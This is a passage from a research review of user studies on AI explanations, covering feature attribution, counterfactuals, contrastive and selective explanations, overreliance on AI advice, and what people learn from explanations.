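People who saw attributions were right in 84 to 95 per cent of cases when they had the bars in front of them. This was significantly better than the control group on all three datasets, but it isn't strong evidence that they understood the model. Attributions add up, at least approximately, to the model's output, so people can work out the answer by comparing the total length of the bars on each side. In an earlier study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud during the same task, and all those who saw attributions ended up roughly adding the bars, one of them by counting how many were blue.

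Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers hid the bars. People who had practised with attributions scored 11 points above the control group on income, 5 points above it on wine and 1 point below it on forests. None of these differences was significant in the appendix's tests. Importance scores gave a significant benefit only for wine. The researchers report in the main text that both groups "significantly outperformed" people who never saw an explanation and that this shows lasting learning, but only one of the six comparisons in the appendix shows a significant benefit.

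The experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, though, because its control group was small. For every person who got no explanation, the researchers assigned four to importance scores and two to attributions, because they mainly wanted to study how people reason with scores. If the assignment went to plan, the control group had about 48 people, or 16 per dataset.

The students' comments also show a weakness of importance scores. Without the negative bars, people could see that alcohol content mattered but not which type of wine it pointed to. Some worked out the direction from earlier examples and added up the scores. Others looked for earlier wines with similar values on the highest-scoring features. A few ignored the wine and looked for patterns in the scores, such as whether acidity scored higher than alcohol. Bin Rawshan and colleagues later matched the online participants' answers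 to these strategies, using a computer model of how people recall past examples. When importance scores were visible, 22 to 35 per cent of sessions best fitted a strategy that did not use them.

People may learn more from attributions if they see them on carefully chosen cases. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), participants with LIME or SHAP explanations answered a set of prediction questions, then studied more explained examples from near the model's decision boundary, including counterfactual cases and cases the model had got wrong. When they answered the same questions about the same cases again, the number of people who answered correctly rose from 4 to 15 for LIME, a significant improvement, and from 7 to 12 for SHAP. Practice could explain part of the gain, but the result suggests that counterfactual cases can usefully supplement attributions.

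### Counterfactual images

A highlighted region does not show what a classifier found there. This is a particular problem in medical images, where the important information is often a texture or a structure. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) therefore developed a program that creates a counterfactual by altering a medical image until the classifier changes its answer, so that a layperson can compare the two pictures. They tested it against LIME and LRP, which both highlight the parts of an image that mattered most. Röber and colleagues list this among the studies in which counterfactuals improved people's measured performance, so it is one of the few results in favour of counterfactuals from an experiment that included attribution.

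Images like these are harder to produce automatically for everyday scenes. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021) used a system that answers questions about photographs. Participants predicted whether the system would answer correctly on a new image, rather than what its answer would be. People who had seen counterfactual images did better than people who had seen no examples. But when the researchers used the system's own attention values to choose which objects to remove from a picture, the improvement was no longer significant over either no examples or random ones. The most effective computer-generated images relied on people marking the important regions by hand. A deployed system would not normally have those markings, so the better result may be hard to reproduce in practice.

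### What people read into an explanation

People can also use an explanation correctly for one purpose and draw false conclusions from it about something else. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this by asking 200 people to judge statements about a model instead of predicting its output. The models used medical measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to decide whether a person was at high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

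- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall, not for a single output.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how one person's result changes as two measurements vary.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving changes that would have moved the person to low risk.
- **Model architecture:** the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them. For example, a chart of feature importance shows that BMI matters but not whether a higher BMI raises the risk. Similarly, a counterfactual that mentions glucose and BMI does not show that these are the two most important measurements.

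When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85 per cent of the time with the decision surface, 68 per cent with feature importance, 53 per cent with the counterfactual and 50 per cent with the model itself. When it did not, participants did best with counterfactuals, but even then only 39 per cent realised they couldn't know the answer. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest to understand are also the easiest to misinterpret.

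A simpler reason for part of this pattern may be that people confused by an explanation are more likely to answer that a statement is impossible to infer. This would lower their scores on statements that could be inferred from the explanation and raise their scores on the rest, as happened with counterfactuals.

Xuan and colleagues also showed each explanation in its usual format, a chart for feature importance and a sentence for the counterfactual, and wrote different statements for each. So the advantage of feature importance over counterfactuals could come from the chart or from easier statements. Forrest and colleagues found that the format of the attributions made almost no difference in a small study on loans, but they did not ask people to predict the model's output.

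Participants in Xuan and colleagues' study rated counterfactuals as harder to understand and less detailed than feature importance, the opposite of what we would expect if people prefer contrastive explanations. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they had gone beyond the evidence. When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, but when it gave too little, those who answered wrongly were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell.

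## Decision experiments with contrastive explanations

In a decision experiment, participants see a case, the AI's recommendation and usually an explanation, and then make the final decision themselves. Researchers score that decision against the correct answer, whereas in forward simulation they score participants' answers against the AI's output. An explanation can raise the score by persuading people to follow an AI that is usually right, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

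To tell whether an explanation helps people or only persuades them, researchers include cases where the AI is wrong, often more of them than it would normally produce. When a decision has only two options, following one more correct recommendation adds a correct decision, and following one more wrong recommendation removes one. If an explanation leads people to follow six more recommendations and five are right, they gain four correct decisions. If only three are right, they gain none. If the AI is right two-thirds of the time and the six are typical of its advice, people gain two correct decisions without getting any better at judging that advice.

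Experiments also differ in when the advice appears. Some show it immediately, while others ask for a first answer, then reveal the advice and let people revise their answer. The second design lets researchers see who changed their mind and whether they should have, but people who have just committed to an answer may be less willing to give it up.

### Decisions with feature attribution

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared attribution with examples as explanations. Their 26 participants either judged from a census profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed from an online biography which of five professions someone had. Everyone first decided 16 cases alone, then decided them again with the AI's prediction and an explanation, and thought aloud as they decided. The explanation was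 a set of LIME scores for eight cases and, for the other eight, the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right in 10 of the 16 cases.

Working alone, participants were right 61 per cent of the time about income and 60 per cent about professions. With LIME they scored 61 and 64 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. With examples they scored 71 per cent on both tasks, better than either the people or the AI alone. (The gain over working alone was significant for professions, p = 0.04, but not for income, p = 0.07.)

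Chen and colleagues also break the decisions down by whether the AI was right. Adding their two tasks together shows where the difference arose.

| | Correct when deciding alone | Correct with the AI and explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, LIME (130 decisions) | 95 | 114 |
| AI right, examples (130 decisions) | 88 | 114 |
| AI wrong, LIME (78 decisions) | 31 | 16 |
| AI wrong, examples (78 decisions) | 38 | 34 |

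People did equally well with LIME and with examples when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people with LIME gave about half as many correct answers as they had given alone, while people with examples gave only slightly fewer.

The participants' comments suggest why. People who were unsure of their own answer looked for something wrong in the LIME scores and tended to defer to the AI if they found nothing. In the biographies, LIME highlighted words in red and blue, and one participant described the resulting strategy as "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading. Examples gave people a more obvious warning that the AI might be wrong. In 13 of the 24 cases where someone with examples correctly kept their own answer over the AI's, they could see that the AI had been wrong about both similar people.

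The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is not quite fair, because only the examples came with true answers. People did more than copy those answers, though, since the answer for the most similar case would have been right only 60 to 63 per cent of the time. The program picked the examples for their similarity, whatever their outcome, so they were not designed to be contrastive.

The experiment also had no condition that showed the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the wrong predictions alone might have misled people just as much. Chen and colleagues cite four earlier studies that included this comparison and found that attribution increased overreliance. Their own results are exploratory, and 73 per cent of their participants used machine learning tools often or considered themselves experts.

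A larger study, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), analysed the choices of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some participants also saw an explanation. Overall, first choices were right 65.5 per cent of the time and final choices 72.3 per cent. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, or 73.3 per cent, so participants would have done at least as well by copying it.

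When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Compared with no explanation, a written description of SHAP values multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and a bar chart of them multiplied the odds by 4.9, although both estimates are very imprecise.

More switching did not mean better judgement. The table shows how often people with SHAP explanations switched to the AI's answer.

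| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People new to AI who read the text followed good and bad advice almost equally often. Experienced people who saw the chart were more likely to switch when the AI was wrong than when it was right. Spillner and colleagues reported these percentages descriptively and did not test the differences between groups.

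The comparison with no explanation has another weakness. The group that saw no explanation took part in an earlier round, in which the researchers had decided the AI's suggestions in advance. The group that saw SHAP values took part in a later round with a real model, so some of the extra switching could come from the change of AI.

Many participants hardly read the explanations. The median time for a final choice was 5.9 seconds. In one case, the researchers hid in the explanation an instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87 per cent of those shown it did not follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them, which suggests that explanations mostly influence people when the AI disagrees with them.

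### Contrastive advice about insulin

van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating XAI*, ran two experiments on contrastive explanations. Healthy participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to decide whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Each situation listed three factors, such as the temperature, planned exercise and hours of sleep. An invented system advised a higher or lower dose.

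One group saw rule-based explanations, which gave the values at which the advice would change. For example, participants might read that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and that it would have advised a normal dose above 30 degrees. Another group saw example-based explanations, which described two past situations as similar as possible to the current one: one where the same advice had proved correct, and one where the alternative had. The control group saw the advice with no explanation.

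The first experiment tested understanding. The 45 participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted its advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the decisive factor than either other group (p < 0.001), while examples made no significant difference. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved predictions of the advice (p = 0.264).

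van der Waa and colleagues summarise this as a small positive effect of rules on understanding. The effect on naming the factor was actually large, as the type of explanation accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in scores. But each rule had named the decisive factor during training, so people could do well by remembering which factors the rules had mentioned. To predict the advice, they also had to know the thresholds and apply them to new situations, and many participants said afterwards that they found this difficult. Some wanted to know why a rule held at all. The rules did make people feel that they understood the system better than the control group did (p = 0.001), but across all participants this feeling had almost no relation to how well they predicted its advice (r = −0.007).

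The second experiment, with 45 different people, tested participants' decisions. This time the system used some wrong thresholds. For instance, people needed a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the system accounted for heat only above 31. Its advice was right two-thirds of the time. Participants practised on 18 situations, with feedback on whether their decisions were correct, and then made 30 decisions while seeing the system's advice and explanations.

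People followed the advice more often with examples (p < 0.001) and with rules (p = 0.049) than with no explanation. The result for rules depended on excluding one participant from that group who had followed the advice only a third of the time. Decision accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.192).

From this, van der Waa and colleagues conclude that both explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is incorrect. But they reported only how often people followed the advice overall, without separating right from wrong advice, so the conclusion has to come from combining the two results. If people follow more advice and make exactly as many correct decisions as before, half of the extra advice they follow must be wrong. Both groups with explanations made slightly more correct decisions than the control group, so less than half of the extra advice they followed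 may have been wrong.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful improvement in decisions. With 15 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss a true difference of d = 0.5 about three-quarters of the time. An experiment on exercise recommendations, designed mainly to test learning, also found that contrastive explanations changed neither accuracy nor overreliance.

The task may have put the contrastive designs at a disadvantage. The researchers limited the advice to a higher or lower dose, partly to avoid several possible foils, and with only two outputs a contrast does little to narrow down the causes. No participants saw a feature attribution, so the results can't show whether rules and examples are more or less persuasive than SHAP or LIME.

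### Emotions in speech

Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, used a task with more alternatives. Their system classified short recordings of actors' voices into eight categories (neutral, calm, happy, fearful, surprised, sad, disgusted and angry). Attribution is awkward for sound because it is usually shown as coloured regions on a spectrogram (a picture of the frequencies in a recording over time), which most people can't read.

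Zhang and Lim also object to the simplest contrastive version of attribution, which subtracts the scores for one output from the scores for another. They argue that people want to know which facts differ rather than which scores. In the example of the flats, this would mean telling the renter that flat A is 10 minutes from work and flat B is 30, not that the commute favours A by two points.

They built three kinds of explanation to match the stages by which, according to cognitive psychology, people make sense of what they perceive:

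- **Contrastive saliency** highlights the parts of the recording that matter for telling one emotion from another.
- **A counterfactual synthetic** is an artificial version of the recording that expresses a different emotion, so that people can listen to both.
- **Contrastive cues** describe how the two recordings differ in six familiar properties, namely shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and the proportion of pauses.

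A contrastive cue might be that the system classified a voice as angry rather than sad because the voice was louder and faster. The system produces this cue by generating a sad version of the recording, measuring both versions, and giving more weight to differences in the parts that the saliency map marks as important.

In a controlled study of decision performance and trust, Zhang and Lim found that participants benefited from counterfactuals, and more so when cues accompanied them, but did not benefit from saliency. This is one of the more encouraging results for contrastive explanation. The choice of foil matters in this task because anger and sadness differ in different ways than anger and fear do.

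Contrast alone cannot account for the result, because the saliency maps were contrastive too. The cues and synthetic recordings gave people something they could recognise, whereas the saliency maps left them to guess what was special about a highlighted moment. Similarly, in Luss and colleagues' study of face images, the contrastive explanations that stated their reasons in words got the highest ratings. Because the saliency maps were designed for contrast, the experiment also does not directly compare contrastive cues with the attributions people usually see.

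### Counterfactuals and attribution in the same experiment

A direct comparison comes from Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. They divided 288 people into six groups, each of which approved or rejected loan applications with a different kind of help. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its general accuracy of 83 per cent. The remaining four groups saw all this together with one of the following explanations:

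- SHAP values in a bar chart
- a rule that was nearly always enough to produce the AI's prediction
- three similar applications from the training data
- three counterfactual versions of the application

After eight practice cases with feedback, everyone judged the same eight applications. The AI was right about five of them.

The main test gives only weak support for the abstract's claim that counterfactuals "enhanced overall accuracy". Compared with having no AI, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 1.5 (p = 0.0149) and SHAP values by about 1.4 (p = 0.0349). Cau and Spano had set a significance threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses, so neither result counts as significant. Comparisons between pairs of groups found no significant differences either. The estimated odds of a correct decision were only about 5 per cent higher with counterfactuals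 than with SHAP, a difference far too small for the study to detect reliably.

In a follow-up analysis, the effect of counterfactuals on accuracy depended on whether the AI's prediction was right or wrong (p = 0.0133). Cau and Spano take this and related results to mean that counterfactuals encourage people to follow correct predictions but can sometimes confuse them when the AI is right. The coefficients suggest a simpler reading. If wrong predictions are the model's baseline, as the reported results imply, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. Counterfactuals would then have helped people resist bad advice, the opposite of what happened with LIME in Chen and colleagues' study. But the analysis was exploratory, and the AI was wrong about only three applications, so the pattern could be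 specific to those three.

Examples had no measurable effect on accuracy in Cau and Spano's study, although they had helped in Chen and colleagues' study. This may be because Cau and Spano showed only what the AI had predicted for similar people, while Chen and colleagues also showed the correct answers. Without those answers, participants couldn't see when the AI had been wrong.

None of the explanations influenced people as clearly as the AI's stated confidence did. The odds that people agreed with the AI were more than three times as high when its confidence was high as when it was low. The explanations differed more in how people rated them than in how they affected behaviour. Participants found counterfactuals significantly harder to understand than SHAP values (p = 0.015), even though they performed no worse with counterfactuals. Cau and Spano cite a similar result from a 2025 study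 by Chae and others, in which counterfactuals improved performance but people found them less satisfying and less understandable.

Other comparisons have been less favourable to counterfactuals. Cau and Spano describe a study by Wang and Yin in which people predicted whether offenders would reoffend. Among people with some knowledge of the subject, attribution supported understanding, awareness of the AI's uncertainty and well-placed trust better than the other explanations did. In the house-price study by Röber and colleagues, the type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people chose to rely on the AI.

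### Evidence for and against

All these designs explain a recommendation that people can already see. People start from that recommendation and may look for reasons to accept it instead of weighing the alternatives. Miller later proposed evaluative, or hypothesis-driven, decision support, in which the system shows the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. For the renter in the earlier example, the system would show that the short commute counts in favour of flat A and the street noise counts against it, do the same for flat B, and leave the renter to choose.

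Without a recommendation to copy, people can't overrely on the AI in the usual sense, but they can still give too much weight to misleading evidence. Withholding the recommendation also has a drawback when the AI judges better than the person does, because the person loses useful information. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people became nearly seven percentage points more accurate after seeing the AI's suggestion, even though they often followed it when it was wrong.

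Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested a design close to Miller's proposal. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. The claims came from a collection that people had written to be hard to check, and each participant judged 20, half of them true. There were five groups of 16:

- The first saw only the claims.
- The second also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, much as if they had used a search engine.
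- The third saw a paragraph in which ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) gave its verdict and the reasons for it.
- The fourth saw two ChatGPT paragraphs side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no verdict.
- The fifth saw the Wikipedia paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78 per cent of the claims. The following table compares the one-sided explanation with search results and with no help.

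| Help given | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People who read the explanation were as accurate overall as people who read the Wikipedia paragraphs, and took less than half the time. But on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, they did worse than chance. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed anything wrong. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted it.

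Showing both sides significantly reduced this overreliance. But neither two-sided explanations nor search results combined with a one-sided explanation made people more accurate than search results alone. Si and colleagues conclude that reading the source passages is still the more reliable way to check a claim, even though it takes longer. With 16 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in accuracy between the two-sided explanation and search results.

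The two-sided explanation added an opposing argument to the one-sided version and removed ChatGPT's verdict. Either change could have reduced overreliance. A group that saw both arguments and the verdict would have helped separate the effects of the two changes, as would a group that saw only the verdict.

Si and colleagues call the pair of arguments a contrastive explanation, but it is not contrastive in Lipton's sense, because neither paragraph has to identify what makes the difference between the two answers. Every claim is either true or false, so one paragraph always argues for the wrong answer. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. In arguing against it, ChatGPT counted proposed future missions as past visits and cited Neptune's 14 known moons as evidence that the planet did not have more than 13.

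Such a paragraph is an argument about the claim, not an account of how the model reached a verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting the model's decision process. When two opposing paragraphs both sound plausible, people who know little about the subject have to find the faulty argument themselves, and the two-sided display did not include the Wikipedia passages they would need to do so.

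## Decision experiments with selective explanations

Selective explanations give people less to read than arguments for both answers do. They show only some of the model's reasons, in line with Miller's finding that people expect one or two causes rather than the whole list. Decision experiments test whether people who see fewer of the model's reasons catch more of its mistakes.

### How to choose the reasons

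The simplest selection rule is to keep only the reasons with the largest contributions. Many attribution displays already do this, because they would otherwise have to show a score for every word in a long text.

A designer can instead keep the reasons that the recipient considers relevant. In the example of the flats, that could mean telling a light sleeper about the street noise. Or the designer can withhold part of the explanation to make people think. The renter might read that flat A has the shorter commute but have to compare the noise herself.

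*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds two criteria based on the recipient. Someone debugging a model may want the reasons that look abnormal, and a refused loan applicant may want the ones that are easiest to change. The experiments tested only selection by relevance.

### Predicting which words a reader finds relevant

Lai and colleagues asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's help. They trained the AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it classified 85.2 per cent of the test reviews correctly. LIME picked out the ten words with the highest importance scores in each review. The display coloured positive words blue and negative words red, with darker shades for stronger contributions.

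The control group saw this display, which Lai and colleagues call the original, unselected explanation. But LIME had already selected ten words by the size of their weights, so the experiments compared selection by size alone with selection by size and then relevance.

To learn what people considered relevant, the researchers had them go through ten sample reviews, chosen because their important words recur in many other reviews. They collected this input in two ways:

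- **Open-ended input:** participants wrote down the words they would use to judge the review.
- **Critique-based input:** participants saw the words the AI had highlighted and agreed or disagreed that each was important.

The answers trained a small "belief prediction model", which estimates whether the same person would find a word relevant in a new review. The model represents each word as a list of 100 numbers, v, in which words with similar uses have similar numbers. It then calculates:

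P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·v))

Training adjusts b and the weights w until the probability is high for words the participant chose and low for other words. The model would therefore probably also give "wonderful" a high probability for a person who chose "amazing". If the AI's explanation of a new review included a word the model predicted to be irrelevant, the display turned the word grey, but readers could still see that the AI had used it.

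The model's examples of irrelevant words were random words that the participant had not chosen. Critique-based input also included explicit disagreements, but these were unreliable because people tended to reject any word that went against the review's overall verdict. In a negative review, for example, they might reject "beautiful" even when the AI had correctly marked it as positive.

The model evaluates each word without its context, so it treats the word the same way in every review, which can cause errors. With both kinds of input, "no" and "not" were among the top ten words on the greyed-out list, even though "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

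### Selection from the participant's own input

In Study 1, 118 people were split into three groups of about 40. One group saw the original explanations. The other two first gave input, one open-ended and the other critique-based, and then saw explanations selected to match it. Everyone judged the same 20 new reviews. The researchers included extra reviews that the AI had judged wrongly, so the AI was right about only half of the 20.

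Selection did not significantly change decision accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06). If anything, the open-ended group did worst on both. Its participants supplied an average of 11.1 different words each, against 51.9 for critiques. The ten words they chose most often were all positive or neutral, such as "masterpiece" and "real", so they gave the model little information about negative reviews. The model then greyed out "best" and "like". Critiques also supplied negative words such as "annoying" and "waste", though the resulting models still often greyed out "bad".

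Participants' opinions of the AI improved more than their decisions did. Both groups with selective explanations found the AI more useful than the control group did and felt they understood it better, although the result on understanding was borderline for open-ended input (p = 0.05). They also found the task more mentally demanding, probably because giving input was extra work.

### Selection from a panel's input

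In Study 2, Lai and colleagues trained one belief prediction model for all 161 new participants, using the majority opinion of everyone who had given critiques in Study 1, so the new participants did not have to give their own. Two groups judged randomly chosen reviews, and two judged the 20 reviews from Study 1. In each pair, one group saw original explanations and the other saw selective ones.

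On the random reviews, selection clearly helped.

| | Original explanation | Selective explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The last row follows from the published figures because the AI was right in half the cases. People rejected more of the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its correct advice. Out of every ten wrong recommendations, they accepted about three instead of four or five.

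The gain would be smaller at the AI's normal error rate. If people behaved the same way when the AI was right 85.2 per cent of the time, selection would raise their accuracy from about 88 to 91 per cent, both higher than the AI's own accuracy.

On the 20 reviews from Study 1, however, selective explanations again made no significant difference, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues attribute this to an unrepresentative sample, since most of the mistakes in Study 1 came from two reviews. But both groups saw the same reviews, so the sample didn't favor either group. The differing results suggest that selection helps with some reviews and hurts with others. In Study 1, it reduced errors on the two hardest reviews and increased them on the others. The random sample is a better guide to the average effect because it covers more reviews, but its positive result comes from a single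 comparison of about 80 people.

Neither study had a group that saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. In earlier work by Bansal and others, which Lai and colleagues cite, explanations increased overreliance on the AI in this kind of task, so selection may only have undone some of that increase.

### The effect of being asked for input

Participants in Study 1 found the AI more useful when it gave selective explanations, but participants in Study 2 did not. The 20 reviews that both studies used allow the most direct comparison. On these reviews, selection by critiques made the AI seem more useful to people who had given the critiques themselves, but not to people who saw explanations based on a panel's critiques. Lai and colleagues conclude that the AI seemed more useful because giving input familiarised people with the task and gave them some control over the AI. Perceived understanding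 improved in both studies, so they attribute that improvement to selection.

This inference compares groups from two separate experiments. The explanations in Study 1 also matched each person's own choices, and losing that match could have made the AI seem less useful. With about 40 people per group, Study 2 also had around a 40 per cent chance of missing a difference of d = 0.5. In a cleaner experiment, everyone would give input, and half of them would then see the original explanations.

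Being asked for input can't account for the better decisions on random reviews, because nobody in those groups had given any.

### Holding part of the explanation back

Partial explanations come from research on cognitive forcing, which is meant to make people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people and found that they overrelied on the AI less than with two simple kinds of explanation. The designs helped people more if they had a high need for cognition, meaning they were motivated to make a mental effort.

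One way to encourage thought is to ask people for a first answer before showing them the AI's suggestion. But Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that this reduces overreliance.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on partial explanations. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by lines that are each labelled with a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

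In both experiments, people who saw partial explanations accepted significantly fewer incorrect suggestions than people who saw none, but full explanations reduced overreliance more. This fits poorly with the idea that gaps improve decisions by making people think, because the people who had least to work out for themselves did best. Partial explanations could still be useful where a full explanation isn't available or would take too long to read.

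People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations and performed better. Partial explanations therefore don't remove the problem Buçinca and colleagues found, which is that designs meant to encourage thought are most helpful to people who already like thinking.

The researchers also stress that the effect of an explanation can depend on how difficult the task is. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that this is because people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the effort of simply accepting it. They predicted that an explanation would make no difference on an easy task, where people can check the answer without help. On harder tasks, they predicted that it would reduce overreliance by making the answer easier to check. Their five studies, with 731 people in total,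 supported the general idea that explanations reduce overreliance when they reduce the effort of checking.

This account fits the path and spelling tasks well. Suppose the AI suggests a route with lengths of 3, 4 and 6 and gives a total of 11. An explanation that shows all three lengths lets anyone see that the total should be 13, whereas one that shows only the first two hides the error until the person looks up the third. LIME scores can't be used to check the AI's answer in this way, because they can add up correctly and still support the wrong verdict.

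### When missing reasons harm understanding

An earlier study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), suggested that leaving reasons out of an explanation can confuse people. It distinguished soundness, which is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, from completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers. For example, replacing the real model with a simpler one makes an explanation less sound, while describing only some of the real model's reasoning makes it less complete.

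Seventeen people with no background in computer science each received up to eight song recommendations. The recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes, picked other artists those listeners liked, and used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. A decision tree sorts songs by a series of questions, such as whether a song is louder than some level. The most complete explanations included all 15 listeners and a flow chart of the whole process, while the least complete showed five listeners and no flow chart. The soundest explanations showed a sample of the real trees, and the least sound showed a single question about one feature.

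After each song, participants said why they thought the system had recommended it. The researchers scored participants' understanding as the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, including answers to a final questionnaire in both counts.

| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Reaction to the explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Most trusted |
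| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | Low benefit for the effort |
| High | Low | Among the worst | Low benefit for the effort |
| Low | High | Second-best average | Best benefit for the effort, least trusted |

In Kulesza and colleagues' study, the group with the fullest explanations understood the system best and thought the explanations worth the effort. The researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest one to overwhelm people. The finding agrees with the general preference for complete explanations in Ahn and colleagues' rating study.

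The low-soundness version is the closest to a typical selective explanation because it gave one reason per song. Participants found some of these reasons implausible, and one participant couldn't understand why the system kept using loudness and never energy. Even so, this group understood the system fairly well, perhaps because the flow chart and the full list of listeners gave them background. A short reason for each output may be less harmful if people can also see how the whole system works.

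The study had four or five people per group, far too few to establish any of this, and used no statistical tests. The scoring also favoured complete explanations, because participants earned credit for describing how the system chose artists, which is what the flow chart explained. The study measured understanding, not decisions, so it doesn't contradict Lai and colleagues' results. People may need to know much less about a recommender to notice a wrong recommendation than to describe how the system works.

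### Relevance, length and ease of checking

Lai and colleagues present selection as a way to make AI explanations more like human ones, but it may instead have helped by giving people less to look at. The review stayed the same length and every highlighted word remained legible, but fewer words were in colour. No group saw random words greyed out, or only the five words with the largest scores highlighted, so the experiments can't directly separate the effect of choosing relevant words from the effect of colouring fewer words.

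When the AI was wrong about a random review, only 35.9 per cent of the words highlighted in the original explanation supported the correct answer. Selection raised this to 43.5 per cent. For example, the AI might wrongly label a review negative and highlight six red words that support its label and four blue words that support the correct one. If three of the red words are "this", "to" and "and", greying them out leaves four blue words and three red. Removing words at random would, on average, leave the proportions unchanged, so the shift depended on which words the model removed.

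But the shift may not be why decisions improved. Lai and colleagues found a similar change in the 20 fixed reviews, where people made no fewer mistakes. They also suggest that the grey words could have warned people by showing that the AI had relied on words a person would ignore. *Dissenting Explanations* reports a related result from a task on detecting deceptive reviews. People relied less on a model's predictions when they also saw a conflicting prediction with its own explanation, and their overall accuracy did not fall.

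If the grey words worked as a warning, the design succeeded partly by doing something human explainers usually don't. People who leave out their weakest reasons make their conclusion more convincing, whether or not it is right. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that human explanations rarely aim to help the listener find the explainer's mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account fits the results more easily. Selective highlights and full explanations of paths and spelling may both have helped people check the AI's verdict, even though the highlights reduced the information on display and the full explanations increased it.

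Selection by relevance also requires people to know which reasons are relevant. Almost anyone who reads English can tell that the word "this" is no evidence of a film's quality, but a panel of inexperienced loan officers might dismiss a feature that predicts default. Even with a well-informed panel, greying out the rejected reasons is safer than deleting them, because the model may have used them.

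## Experiments on what people learn from explanations

In decision experiments, researchers score people while they have the AI's help, so the scores don't measure what those people could do without it. Someone can make good decisions by copying good advice, but may learn nothing about the task. Understanding the reasons for the advice should also help people do better on later cases when no AI is available.

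### Testing people without the AI

To measure learning, researchers usually test people without help, let them practise with the AI, and then test them again without it. The first test measures how much each person already knew. People who have learned to reproduce the AI's mistakes do badly on the final test, unlike in forward simulation. Practice alone can improve performance, so a control group works through the same cases without the AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the effect of past assistance on later unaided decisions the "skilling effect". A positive value suggests that the assistance improved people's own judgement, and a negative value suggests deskilling.

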